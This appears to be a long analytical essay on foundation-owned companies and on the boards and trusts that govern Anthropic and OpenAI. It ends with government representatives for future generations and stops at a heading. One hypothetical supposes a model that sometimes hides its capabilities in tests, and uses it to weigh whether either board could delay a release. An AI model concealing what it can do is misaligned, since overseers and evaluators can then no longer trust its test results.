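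## What the record of foundation-owned companies shows

A founder who gives shares to an independent body can give it control of the company as well as money. Founders in northern Europe have done this for more than a century, leaving a long record of how companies behave when nobody can get rich by selling control of them.

In foundation ownership, a foundation holds enough votes to control a business. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (Thomsen, 2018) describes this as a combination of philanthropy and business. Foundation ownership is most common in Denmark, where a foundation controls the brewer Carlsberg, but foundations also own Bosch in Germany and Rolex in Switzerland. Steward-ownership is a broader term for any structure that gives control to a body, such as a purpose trust, that cannot sell it for private gain.

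Many technology founders keep control through shares that carry extra votes. They can usually sell those shares or leave them to their children, whereas a founder who sets up a foundation gives the shares away permanently. Turning a company into a public benefit corporation also leaves control with its stockholders, who still choose the directors and can sell the company.

### How a foundation controls Novo Nordisk

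The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls Novo Nordisk, the Danish company that makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy. It does this through Novo Holdings, which it owns outright. At the end of 2024, Novo Holdings had 28.1 percent of Novo Nordisk's share capital but 77.1 percent of the votes, according to the foundation.

Novo Holdings has so many votes because it owns all of Novo Nordisk's A shares. The company's *Ownership and share model* explains that each A share carries ten times as many votes as a B share, the class other investors can buy. An owner with only A shares would keep a majority of votes until its stake fell to about 9 percent of the capital, so the company can issue many new B shares without endangering the foundation's control. Dividends roughly follow capital, not votes, and most of them go to outside investors.

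The Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Articles of Association* provide for a board of 6 to 12 members, who choose their own successors by a two-thirds vote. They serve one-year terms, which the board can renew until they turn 75. Employees elect additional members, who have no say in choosing the others. The Danish Business Authority checks that the board follows the law and the articles, according to the foundation's *Board Competency Profile*.

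The articles forbid the foundation from ever selling its shares in Novo Holdings, and the board must stop Novo Holdings from selling its A shares. But the board may give up control of Novo Nordisk in a merger or a new share issue if it thinks this is needed to keep the business internationally competitive. That decision requires two thirds of the board and the consent of the Danish foundation authority. Changing the foundation's purposes requires a unanimous board.

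### The Danish evidence

*Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) is the main study of such owners. It follows 394 foundation-owned companies in Denmark from 2003 to 2012 and compares them with about 50,000 other firms a year. The foundation-owned companies averaged 817 employees, against 38 for the other firms, so the study also compares them separately with large firms and with family firms. The table shows the differences after adjustment for size, profits and industry.

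| Foundation-owned companies compared with: | All other firms | Large firms | Family firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in the largest owner's stake | 3.5 points lower | 2.7 points lower | 2.6 points lower |
| Managers leaving each year | 0.07 fewer | 0.08 fewer | 0.03 fewer |
| Share of assets financed by owners, not debt | 11 points higher | 8 points higher | 6 points higher |
| Odds of closing or being absorbed | 36% lower | 58% lower | No clear difference |

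The figures for managers apply to companies that had not lost money the year before. After a loss, the gap with other firms disappeared, and managers left more often than at family firms. So the foundations were probably not just protecting bad managers.

The most striking result is that foundation-owned companies survive longer than others. Thomsen and colleagues estimate that 30 percent of them survive beyond age 40, compared with 10 percent of other companies. Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever*, an earlier summary of the same research project, reports that 60 percent reach age 50, compared with 10 percent of other companies, and 20 percent reach 100, compared with 3 percent. The 30 and 60 percent figures can't both be right for the same group, since a company has to pass 40 before it reaches 50.

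There is less evidence on profitability. The 2018 study did not test whether a longer outlook makes companies more profitable, though it cites earlier work in which foundation-owned companies competed successfully with others. Copenhagen Business School calls their financial caution "fully compatible with performance". *Foundation owned firms* (Draheim and Franke, 2017) found that foundation-owned companies in Germany use more labor than similar firms. This may be good for workers, but it could also mean that the companies are less efficient.

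How a foundation behaves as an owner also seems to matter. Hansmann and Thomsen (2013) found that companies did better when the foundation's board kept more distance from their managers. Their data covered 121 Danish companies, according to the Tinbergen Institute's *ACLE Law & Economics Seminars Amsterdam* (2012). To keep such a distance, the Novo Nordisk Foundation has a rule that nobody should sit on both its board and an operating company's board. But slides by Sørensen (2026) list him as chair of both the foundation and Novo Nordisk.

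### How much selection could explain

A typical founder might set up a foundation about 30 years after starting the company. Companies that fail before then never enter the foundation-owned group, which makes that group look more durable than it is.

This alone could produce a gap as large as the one in the study. Suppose every company has a 4 percent chance of closing each year, whoever owns it, and some founders give their company to a foundation when it is 30 years old. About 66 percent of these foundation-owned companies will reach age 40, because they only have to survive ten more years. About 20 percent of all new companies will reach that age.

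Thomsen and colleagues deal with part of this problem by looking only at companies that had reached age 30. Of these, 30 percent of the foundation-owned companies had disappeared by age 60, compared with 80 percent of the others, or about 1.2 percent and 5.2 percent a year. At the lower rate, a company would have about a 30 percent chance of lasting another century.

Even this comparison probably makes foundations look better than they are. Some founders wait longer than 30 years to set up a foundation, and some may choose one because their company is already stable. The study also counts a company as lost when another firm absorbs it, and a foundation's charter often makes that difficult. Some of the extra survival therefore comes from restrictions on selling the company rather than from how well it was run.

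Foundation ownership probably helps companies stay independent, but by much less than the raw survival figures suggest. After adjustment, foundation-owned companies were not clearly less likely than family firms to close or be absorbed, so having a committed owner may matter more than whether that owner is a foundation. Denmark also has little corruption and a public authority that supervises these foundations. *Corrigendum* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2019) disclosed that nine industrial foundations, including Novo Nordisk's, helped to pay for the research.

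### Hershey's failed sale

The Hershey Trust supports a school for needy children. Unlike Novo Nordisk's foundation, it had no duty to keep its shares in the chocolate company. In 2002, 57 percent of its $5.8 billion in assets was in Hershey stock, and the trustees decided to sell control of the company and diversify.

*Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Klick and Sitkoff, 2008) describes what followed. Hershey's share price rose from $62.50 to $78.30 on the day news of the planned sale came out. Pennsylvania's attorney general had reportedly urged the trustees to diversify, but he was running for governor and the plan was very unpopular in the town of Hershey. He persuaded a court to block the sale temporarily. Wrigley bid $12.5 billion and promised to keep the local factories open, but the trustees voted ten to seven to reject every bid. The share price then fell almost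 12 percent in a day. By November, all seven trustees who had wanted to continue with the sale were leaving the board, along with three others.

Klick and Sitkoff estimate that blocking the sale cost Hershey's shareholders about $2.7 billion, including about $850 million for the trust. These figures come from share prices, so they leave out any losses a sale would have caused the town, and a buyer might have offered a high price partly because it expected to cut jobs. But the trust existed to serve the school's children, not the town. The children had no vote, and in 2006 Pennsylvania's highest court confirmed that the school's alumni association could not sue the trustees. People not yet born would be in an even weaker position.

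Pennsylvania also changed its law after the dispute. Trustees of a charity that controls a listed company must now consider the local economy when they invest. If the attorney general challenges a sale of control, the trustees must prove that the sale is necessary. Rules that stop trustees from selling control can therefore also keep a charity's money in one company, even when selling would be safer for its beneficiaries.

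The trust's purpose has changed in better ways too. Its 1909 deed limited the school to poor, white, fatherless boys. Changes to its terms removed the racial limit in 1970 and allowed girls in 1976. But enrollment did not keep up with the trust's wealth. In 2005 the trust was worth nearly $9 billion, yet at the start of that year the school served no more children than it had in 1963.

### The Guardian and Patagonia

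The Scott Trust has kept more closely to its purpose. The family that owned the British newspaper *The Guardian* created it in 1936 to protect the paper's finances and editorial independence forever. Because a British trust of this kind could not last forever, the trustees moved the shares to a permanent company, The Scott Trust Limited, in 2008. According to Press Gazette, they became the new company's directors and only shareholders. The European Press Prize's *The Scott Trust* says the company's constitution contains the same protections for the paper. But shareholders can normally amend a British company's constitution by a three-quarters vote, so those protections depend largely on who holds the shares.

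Control alone would not have kept *The Guardian* going. In the year to April 2023 its parent company had an operating loss of about £21 million, less than 2 percent of the £1.24 billion endowment that the trust holds to secure the paper's finances in perpetuity (Scott Trust 2018). The trust's purpose also covers only *The Guardian*. In 2025 the group sold *The Observer*, a Sunday paper it had owned since 1993, despite a strike against the deal by many of its journalists.

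In 2022, the owners of Patagonia, an American outdoor clothing company, gave control of the company and most of its stock to two separate organizations. Patagonia's *Kicking off its next 50 years* (2022) announced that the Patagonia Purpose Trust would hold all the voting stock, 2 percent of the total. The other 98 percent went to the Holdfast Collective, a nonprofit that spends its dividends on protecting the environment. The company expected to pay the nonprofit about $100 million a year, roughly 3 percent of the $3 billion value that Fortune (2022) reports.

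Patagonia was already a benefit corporation, according to the Kenan Institute's *Is Patagonia's Yvon Chouinard a Stakeholder Capitalist or an Altruist?*. That status would not have stopped a later owner from selling the company. In a letter published by Patagonia explaining the change in ownership, founder Yvon Chouinard also rejected a stock market listing because he thought it would put short-term profit ahead of responsibility.

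It is too early to know whether the trust will protect Patagonia's purpose. Chouinard was almost 84 when he set it up, and his family guides both the trust and the nonprofit. The trust will face a harder test when people who never knew him run the company and have to choose between its purpose and its profits.

### Conditions that AI companies lack

AI companies look very different from the companies that did well under Danish foundations. Thomsen and colleagues think foundation ownership suits companies that can pay for much of their own growth, because a foundation that wants to keep control is reluctant to bring in outside shareholders. Anthropic and OpenAI still depend on outside money.

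Shares with few or no votes solve part of this problem, as they do at Novo Nordisk. The trust that holds power over Anthropic's board and the foundation that holds power over OpenAI's also have more control than their economic stakes would give them. But investors can refuse to invest unless a company changes its rules, and they can do so each time it needs more money. OpenAI, for example, dropped its cap on investors' returns while it was still losing money.

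American law is another obstacle because it imposes heavy penalties on many foundations that hold a controlling stake of 20 percent or more in a business. The Hershey Trust avoids these penalties because it falls into a special tax category for charities that support other organizations.

Fast competition also makes caution riskier. After the Second World War, Milton Hershey's successor worried so much about the price of cocoa that he rationed the company's products instead of building more factories. According to Klick and Sitkoff, this partly explains why Hershey still had a weaker international presence than Mars, Nestlé or Cadbury sixty years later. An AI company that limited its expansion in the same way could lose its place among the leading developers within a year or two, and its foundation would then control a company with little influence.

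Future people might still want an AI company to be that cautious, because its mistakes could harm people who never bought its products or owned its shares. The Danish research measures how long companies last and how they treat managers and debt, but it doesn't measure their effects on outsiders. A foundation has less reason than an ordinary investor to take risks for profit, but unless its charter says otherwise, it has no particular duty to the people those risks would hurt.

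### When survival is the wrong goal

A foundation can keep a company alive without serving future people. A brewery that lasts 200 years may do little for anyone except its customers and staff. Novo Nordisk's foundation also uses income from the company to help fund medical research, and that research may do more for people in 2126 than the company's survival.

A duty to survive could be dangerous for an AI company. If a rival is about to release a more powerful model, a board that must preserve the company has a reason to release its own first, even without proper testing. The first purpose in the Novo Nordisk Foundation's articles is to provide a stable basis for its companies' business and research. Copying this wording for an AI company would make it harder for the board to justify a long pause.

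A founder who wanted to protect people in 2126 should therefore write a charter that puts their safety above the company's survival. The board would need clear permission to delay or abandon a product even if this might ruin the company. It should also be free to sell the company once the company's decisions no longer matter much to future people, as long as the proceeds stay in the foundation. Hershey's trustees had a similar power on paper, so the founder would need to give someone outside the company the right to defend a sale in court.

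## The trust and the foundation with power over the Anthropic and OpenAI boards

Anthropic and OpenAI each already let a separate body choose directors, though neither body has a charter like that one. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board but has no share in the company's profits. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints all of OpenAI's directors and owns about a quarter of the company. Danish industrial foundations also own part of the companies they control, so the OpenAI Foundation resembles them more closely than Anthropic's trust does.

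### How Anthropic's trust gained its seats

Anthropic announced the trust, a purpose trust under Delaware law, in September 2023. Its five trustees own no shares in the company, according to The Information. The trust's Class T stock lets them elect and remove some of the directors. Lawyers who helped to design the trust wrote in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that Anthropic hoped to achieve both profit and the public good. The trustees' task is to balance the two, not to pursue safety at any cost.

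At first the trust could elect only a minority of the board. According to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a 2024 analysis of the company's charter, the trust would be able to elect three of five directors by May 2027. This would happen sooner if Anthropic raised $6 billion, which it did. The board later grew to seven seats, and the trust could fill four of them.

The trust has been slow to fill empty seats. One trustee left in December 2023 and another in April 2024, and the same analysis criticized the trust for not replacing either. In May 2026 Jay Kreps, one of the directors the trust had elected, resigned from the company's board. The trust had not replaced him by October 7, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by other stockholders, and the chief executive,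 Dario Amodei, could break a tie. The trust went without a majority for more than four months, though it could have restored one at any time by filling the seat.

The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Of the five people Anthropic named in 2023, only Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, remains. When Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, joined in June 2026, the other trustees were Shah, Richard Fontaine and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust*. By late October, Cuéllar was no longer listed as a trustee, the physicist Christopher Stubbs had joined, and one seat was empty. Short terms make it easy to replace a trustee who does the job badly, but they also let a majority drop a colleague who disagrees with them.

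Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Fontaine runs a national security think tank, and none of the four trustees made a career in AI research. They may be able to choose good directors without that background, but they would find it hard to tell when those directors were wrong about a dangerous model.

The trust's powers are also narrow. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the prospectus gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. They can't dismiss the chief executive, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, though the directors they elect could vote to do so. Before the listing, Anthropic had to give the trust advance notice of certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, and the trustees could then ask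 their directors to oppose them.

### Five classes of stock

Anthropic set out five classes of stock in the prospectus for its November 2026 listing.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
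| F | The seven co-founders, through a company called Founder LLC | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

General votes decide most stockholder proposals and elect the directors whom the trust does not choose. The single Class F share keeps its 50.1 percent of the vote however many new shares Anthropic issues. Each founder has one vote on how to cast the share's votes. If a majority of the founders can't agree, the share's votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes.

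According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, a founder can give away 98 percent of their stock and still keep some control over the Class F share. This lets the founders carry out their pledges to donate most of their equity without losing control. The share disappears once Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. If exactly three remain, two of them can direct a majority of the general votes at Anthropic.

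In its filing, quoted by The Straits Times, Anthropic explains the arrangement by saying that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The seven left OpenAI together in 2020 and have stayed together since. Investors who want faster growth can't vote them out, and a hostile buyer can't take control by collecting Class A shares. But nobody else outside the group can vote them out either, even if they are wrong. Having more than one class of stock is common among newly public technology companies. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 that went public in the United States in 2025 did.

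The trust's Class T share has no expiry date, so it should outlast the founders' share. According to The Standard (2026), once the founders' share is gone, Class A holders will control general votes and the board will split into three groups of directors with staggered three-year terms. A buyer would then need more than one yearly election to replace the directors stockholders choose. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point. The trust would then have more power in, say, the 2050s than in the years when the company makes its first decisions about very powerful AI.

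### The seventh director

NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) counts four of the board's seven seats as the trust's. The trust elects three of those four directors by itself. It nominates the fourth, but cannot appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. The founders' votes decide the other three seats, and the founders will probably control the nominating committee.

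Stock exchange rules normally require a committee of independent directors to oversee nominations. The trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from this requirement. Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario Amodei's sister, on the committee. The trust's existence has therefore made it easier for a founder like her to help decide who gets the trust's fourth seat.

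The condition also limits the founders, who can't fill the seat without a nomination from the trust. A director acceptable to both sides may be more useful than one who always votes with one of them. But in a dispute between the founders and the trustees, the trust can count on only three votes.

### Who can remove the trust

Anthropic regards the trust as an experiment and has always given stockholders a way to override it. The trust's designers wanted a safeguard against trustees who misuse their power.

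Before the listing, there were two ways to do it. The first was to amend the charter, which in 2024 required a large stockholder vote and the consent of at least 75 percent of the board, so any two directors on a board of seven could block the change. The second, which was in the charter by September 2026, was a procedure for converting Class T stock into ordinary stock. It required the trust's own consent and a supermajority of several classes of stock.

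The other way was through the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by early October. Large enough supermajorities of stockholders could change the trust without asking the trustees. The required supermajority was to rise as Anthropic gained experience with the trust and its technology became more powerful. AI Lab Watch, a website that monitors AI companies, objected that Anthropic had not publicly shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The objection was fair while the agreement was secret, because outsiders could not judge how hard it would be to assemble the votes.

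The listing changed who has to agree. According to NPR, dissolving the trust now takes the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote among shareholders with voting rights. Published accounts differ on whose votes make up that majority, and the answer matters a great deal:

- If all general votes count, the Class F share already supplies a majority, and seven founders who agree need nobody else.
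- If only Class A shares count, the founders hold about 22 percent and would need roughly another 28 percent from other investors.
- If employees vote through their Class E stock, they could save the trust or help to end it.

Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Roberto Tallarita, an assistant professor at Harvard Law School, similarly told NPR that founders and employees could ally to neutralize the trustees' control. Both views favor the third reading.

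On any of these readings, outside investors can't remove the trust while even one founder objects. This protects the trust better against investors than the old rule did, but hardly protects it against founders who act together. If the rule still required all seven founders' approval after one had died, the trust could become impossible to dissolve. If it required only the remaining founders' approval, the trust would become easier to dissolve as founders died or left.

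Without the Class T share, Anthropic's directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, according to The Standard. But only the company's management and stockholders would choose the directors.

### Five days in November 2023

In November 2023, OpenAI had a fight over who controlled the company. At the time, the board of its nonprofit controlled the whole business, and no investor had a seat. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion on those terms. The board had six members: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley.

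On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the three outsiders fired Altman and removed Brockman as the board's chair. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples publicly. Microsoft learned of the decision only minutes before the public did, and Brockman quit the same day.

The directors had a clear legal right to do this, and no stockholder vote could reverse it, but by Monday they had nearly lost control. Microsoft offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any employees who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it and publicly said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Many employees also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

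Late on November 21 the company announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers, neither of whom worked for OpenAI, joined him. A law firm that investigated the dismissal concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its authority but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and found no sign that worries about product safety had caused it. Altman then rejoined the board.

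Some people conclude from this that a mission-driven board has no real power over an AI company, because the employees can leave and take their knowledge to a competitor. Others blame the directors, who had no permanent successor ready, did not prepare the company's main partner and never gave employees a convincing reason for firing Altman. Toner later said he had withheld information for years, and that the board learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter. If the directors had published such examples on the first day, they might have kept more support.

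Both explanations are probably partly right. A board with better evidence and a popular successor could have lasted longer, but it would still have faced employees who stood to lose a lot of money. The dispute was about honesty, so it is only indirect evidence of what would happen if a board stopped a dangerous release. Employees might be more sympathetic to a safety decision they understood, especially if some of them had asked for it.

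### What the OpenAI Foundation received in 2025

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation received 26 percent of the company, worth about $130 billion at the time. It also received a warrant for more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. A tenfold rise would take the company's value from about $500 billion to $5 trillion or more. The Foundation would receive the extra shares in 2040 at the earliest, and they could benefit later generations if it kept them.

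In return, the Foundation gave up the nonprofit's claim to all profits above the old limits on investors' returns. The table compares that claim with a 26 percent stake, assuming for illustration that the limits added up to $1 trillion and ignoring the warrant and any later share sales.

| Eventual value of OpenAI | Nonprofit's part under the old limits | Foundation's 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
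| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | About $350 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The shares are worth more if OpenAI does moderately well, and much less if it earns a windfall. OpenAI argues that it needed to offer investors ordinary shares to raise enough money, and a company that can't raise money may never be worth $10 trillion. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, Mowshowitz compares the deal to talking a mugger down from all your money to half. He accepts that the nonprofit did much better than under OpenAI's earlier plan, but thinks that plan was a poor baseline. For people in 2126, who have the most to gain from a claim on extreme profits, the change looks like a bad trade unless the warrant turns out to be very large.

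The Foundation kept more control over the company than its stake alone would give it. Special voting rights let it appoint every director and replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. It keeps these rights even when the company sells new shares to investors and the Foundation's percentage stake shrinks.

### Conditions from two attorneys general

The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, could have gone to court to stop the restructuring. They agreed not to object after OpenAI made 20 concessions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which the state and the nonprofit signed on October 27, contains the concessions made to California.

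When the OpenAI company's directors make decisions about safety and security, they may not consider stockholders' financial interests, only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, considers this the most important concession. Anthropic's directors, by contrast, have to balance stockholders' financial interests against the public benefit in every decision, including those about safety.

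The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also stop the company from releasing a model, even one that passes the company's own risk thresholds, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, attends the company's board meetings and receives all the safety and security information that directors get, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports. The company must also let the Foundation use its models and research and consult its staff.

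The same people sit on most of both boards, which weakens the Foundation as a check. Transformer described the two boards as virtually identical after the restructuring, except for Kolter, and the Foundation's directors as largely deferring to Altman. OpenAI lists Altman among the Foundation's eight directors. Delaware gave OpenAI a year, until October 2026, to have at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, who do not serve on the company's board, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). With only two such directors, the other six would still be overseeing a board on which they sit.

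The attorneys general can monitor OpenAI through regular meetings and advance notice of significant changes in its governance. The California agreement also commits OpenAI to keep operating in the state, according to JD Supra's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments*.

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the result a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal but still contrary to its charitable mission. The critics could lose some of what they won. One critic told Fortune (2026) in June that it would not be surprising if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement because the company's structure made it hard to list at a good price. The attorneys general could refuse, but they might find it awkward to block a listing that would bring their states a great deal of tax revenue.

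### The two bodies compared

| | Anthropic's trust | OpenAI Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | No financial stake; the founders can probably veto one of its four directors | Owns about a quarter of the company; most of its directors also sit on the company's board |
| Information | Mainly through the directors it elects | Its safety chair sees what the company's directors see on safety |
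| Enforcement | The company and large, long-term stockholders can enforce the trust agreement | Two state attorneys general |
| Succession | Trustees elect their successors every year | The board fills its own vacancies |
| Duty to future people | "Long-term benefit of humanity" | Benefit to "all of humanity" |

Anthropic's trustees have less of a financial conflict of interest than the OpenAI Foundation's directors. If a new model raised OpenAI's value by 10 percent from its November level, a 26 percent stake would gain about $32 billion. That money might cure diseases, but it would still give the Foundation's directors a reason to approve the release. Anthropic's trust would gain nothing from a similar release. The trust gets no income from its share, however, so it has no wealth of its own to hire researchers or lawyers.

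OpenAI's arrangement is stronger on enforcement. If Anthropic's trustees neglected their purpose, only the company they oversee and its large stockholders could sue them. The 2024 charter analysis raises this as a possible loophole, but reports an independent adviser's view that such terms are normal in Delaware and matter only if the trustees break the rules. Even so, the company and its stockholders have a financial reason to complain about trustees who are too cautious, but little reason to complain about those who do nothing.

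Both companies are public benefit corporations, so Delaware law also lets their stockholders sue directors who fail to balance profit with the public benefit. To sue, stockholders need at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. A charity that cared about people in 2126 could therefore buy $2 million of Anthropic stock and sue. It would probably lose, because a court must accept any informed and disinterested decision that a person of sound judgment could approve. No one has tested the rule against a public benefit corporation of this size. An Associated Press story published by ABC News names the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade among the few other public benefit corporations with listed shares.

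Neither company's stated purpose mentions people not yet born. The phrases "long-term" and "all of humanity" can easily include them, and Anthropic's directors must also consider everyone the company's conduct materially affects. But no trustee or director is specifically assigned to speak for future people, and neither body has to report publicly how its decisions affect them. A board could favor people living in the 2030s over those living in 2126 without breaking any clear rule.

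### A release worth $30 billion

*Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) urges investors to ask whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Suppose that in 2028 an AI company misses its target and has a new model ready. The model would bring in $30 billion in its first three months, but in tests it sometimes hides what it can do, and the safety staff want three more months to find out why. The chief executive wants to release it now because a competitor is about to launch something similar.

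If the company is Anthropic, the safety staff can take their case to the board's safety and risk committee. In October 2026 its members were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, both of whom the trust had elected. The two can bring the question to the full board. If the trust's three directors vote to wait and the founders' three vote to release, the seventh director decides.

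If the seventh director votes for release, the trust cannot block it on its own. It can replace its own three directors, but they already agree with it, and removing the seventh requires the consent of a committee that the founders probably control. If the seventh director votes to wait, the board can order a delay and dismiss a chief executive who ignores the order.

The founders could then try to dissolve the trust. Tallarita uses a dispute over this kind of delay as an example of how founders and employees might combine against the trustees. All seven founders would have to agree, so one who sided with the safety staff could stop the stockholder vote. Organizing the vote would probably take several weeks, which is less than three months. Employees would have strong reasons to side with the founders. NPR estimates that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold $232 billion of its stock, an average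 of about $44 million each. But many of them joined because of the company's reputation for safety, and a public fight could damage both that reputation and the share price.

If the company is OpenAI, the Foundation's safety committee can halt the release without winning a vote of the company's board. The directors can't lawfully use the $30 billion as an argument against halting the release. They could still argue that waiting would let a more careless competitor take the lead, which would be bad for humanity. That might be true, but a director who wanted the money would be likely to make the same argument. Sarah Kreps of Cornell worries that competition from Chinese models that answer dangerous questions might similarly lead American companies to loosen their own limits.

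Altman and his allies on the Foundation's board could respond by trying to replace the committee's members. The attorneys general might get advance notice and object. Employees could threaten to leave, as they did in 2023, and investors could refuse to provide more money. The committee would need to explain its decision quickly and in detail, which the 2023 board failed to do.

OpenAI's committee therefore has the stronger legal power to stop this release, but it is much less certain that its members would use it against colleagues and a popular chief executive. Anthropic's trustees have less to gain from the release, but they can act only through directors, and their influence depends heavily on who holds the seventh seat.

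Both companies' structures protect a chief executive who wants to wait from investors who want to sell fairly well, but they are much less reliable at restraining a reckless chief executive. Anthropic has warned its investors that it may delay or abandon profitable opportunities. Its Class A shareholders can't outvote the founders, and OpenAI's investors can't appoint directors. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, contrasts both companies with Twitter, whose directors would have breached their duties if they had refused Elon Musk's high offer in 2022 because they distrusted him.

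Even a successful veto would hold back only one company's model. If a competitor released a similar model a month later, the public would face much the same danger, and the cautious company would have lost revenue. As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus, the company will not slow the most advanced AI work on its own and thinks most measures to slow it would have to cover the whole industry.

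## Giving future people a voice in government decisions

Only governments can make rules that cover the whole AI industry, and governments answer to living voters. A government can also represent future people by having a living person or body speak or act for them when it makes decisions. Unlike a member of parliament, this representative never hears from the people they represent and cannot be voted out by them.

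A representative's powers can have four strengths:

- **Advice:** the representative gives an opinion, which the government may ignore.
- **A duty to give reasons:** the government may reject the advice but must explain why in public.
- **Standing to sue:** the representative can ask a court whether the government has broken the law.
- **A veto:** the representative can stop a decision, either permanently or for a limited time. The temporary kind is a suspensive veto.

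Most existing representatives of future people have only weak powers. Rose (2024) compared such bodies in *Institutional Proxy Representatives of Future Generations* and found that they can usually voice future people's interests but often have no way to respond when a government ignores them.

| Body | Strongest power | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Israel's Commission for Future Generations, 2001 | Time to prepare an opinion before a committee debated a bill | Closed in 2006, after one term |
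| Hungary's ombudsman for future generations, 2008 | Court action and a suspensive veto | Reduced in 2012 to a deputy's post in a general human rights office |
| Finland's Committee for the Future, 1993 | Advice to parliament | Permanent since 2000 |
| Wales's Future Generations Commissioner, 2015 | Reviews that public bodies must answer | Still at work, with a term that runs to 2030 |
| UN Declaration on Future Generations, 2024 | None, because it is not legally binding | Governments plan to review progress in 2028 |

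### Why Israel and Hungary cut back their offices

The Knesset, Israel's parliament, had to send every bill to its commissioner for future generations. If he thought a bill mattered to future generations, the responsible committee had to invite him to its debate and give him reasonable time to prepare. According to the Knesset Commission for Future Generations, he could also demand documents from government ministries and other public bodies, though a minister could withhold anything that might endanger national security.

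The right to preparation time was weaker than a power to delay laws, though writers often describe it as one. The official Hebrew text, the Knesset's *חוק הכנסת (תיקון מס' 14), התשס"א-2001* (2001), lets the committee's chair decide how much time is reasonable. The only person to hold the post, the former judge Shlomo Shoham, wrote that commissioners who caused delays risked antagonizing all sides. He rarely used the right, and then only behind the scenes.

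Members of the Knesset still thought the commissioner had too much authority to interfere in their work, and they objected to the cost. According to the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017), one member complained that the commission did not separate giving facts from deciding what was morally good.

Hungary's ombudsman could go to court and delay some decisions. Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations*, report that politicians in both countries came to see these offices as too intrusive. John and MacAskill, in *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, conclude that bodies with vetoes or similar powers are currently too partisan to survive a change of government.

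Two cases are weak evidence for that, and both have other explanations. The six legislators who introduced the Israeli bill all belonged to one small party, Shinui, which lost all its seats in the 2006 election. The commission therefore lost its main supporters at about the time it ended. In Hungary, the governing party had a two-thirds majority and was replacing the whole constitution. It merged several ombudsmen's offices into one, so the office for future generations may not have been singled out.

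Institutions with weak powers can also be abolished. The US Office of Technology Assessment could only advise Congress, but Congress closed it in 1995. It had produced about 750 studies since 1972, and John and MacAskill cite an estimate that its work on synthetic fuels helped save about $60 billion.

All three offices depended for their existence on the politicians they advised or restrained. In interviews with Averchenkova and colleagues, experts most often named support from several parties as the best protection. Finland's committee has this support almost by design, because it is made up of members of parliament from different parties. Once every term, it prepares parliament's reply to a government report on the future. But politicians who want to be reelected may not reliably protect future people's interests when those conflict with the interests of voters.

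### What Wales gained from a duty to give reasons

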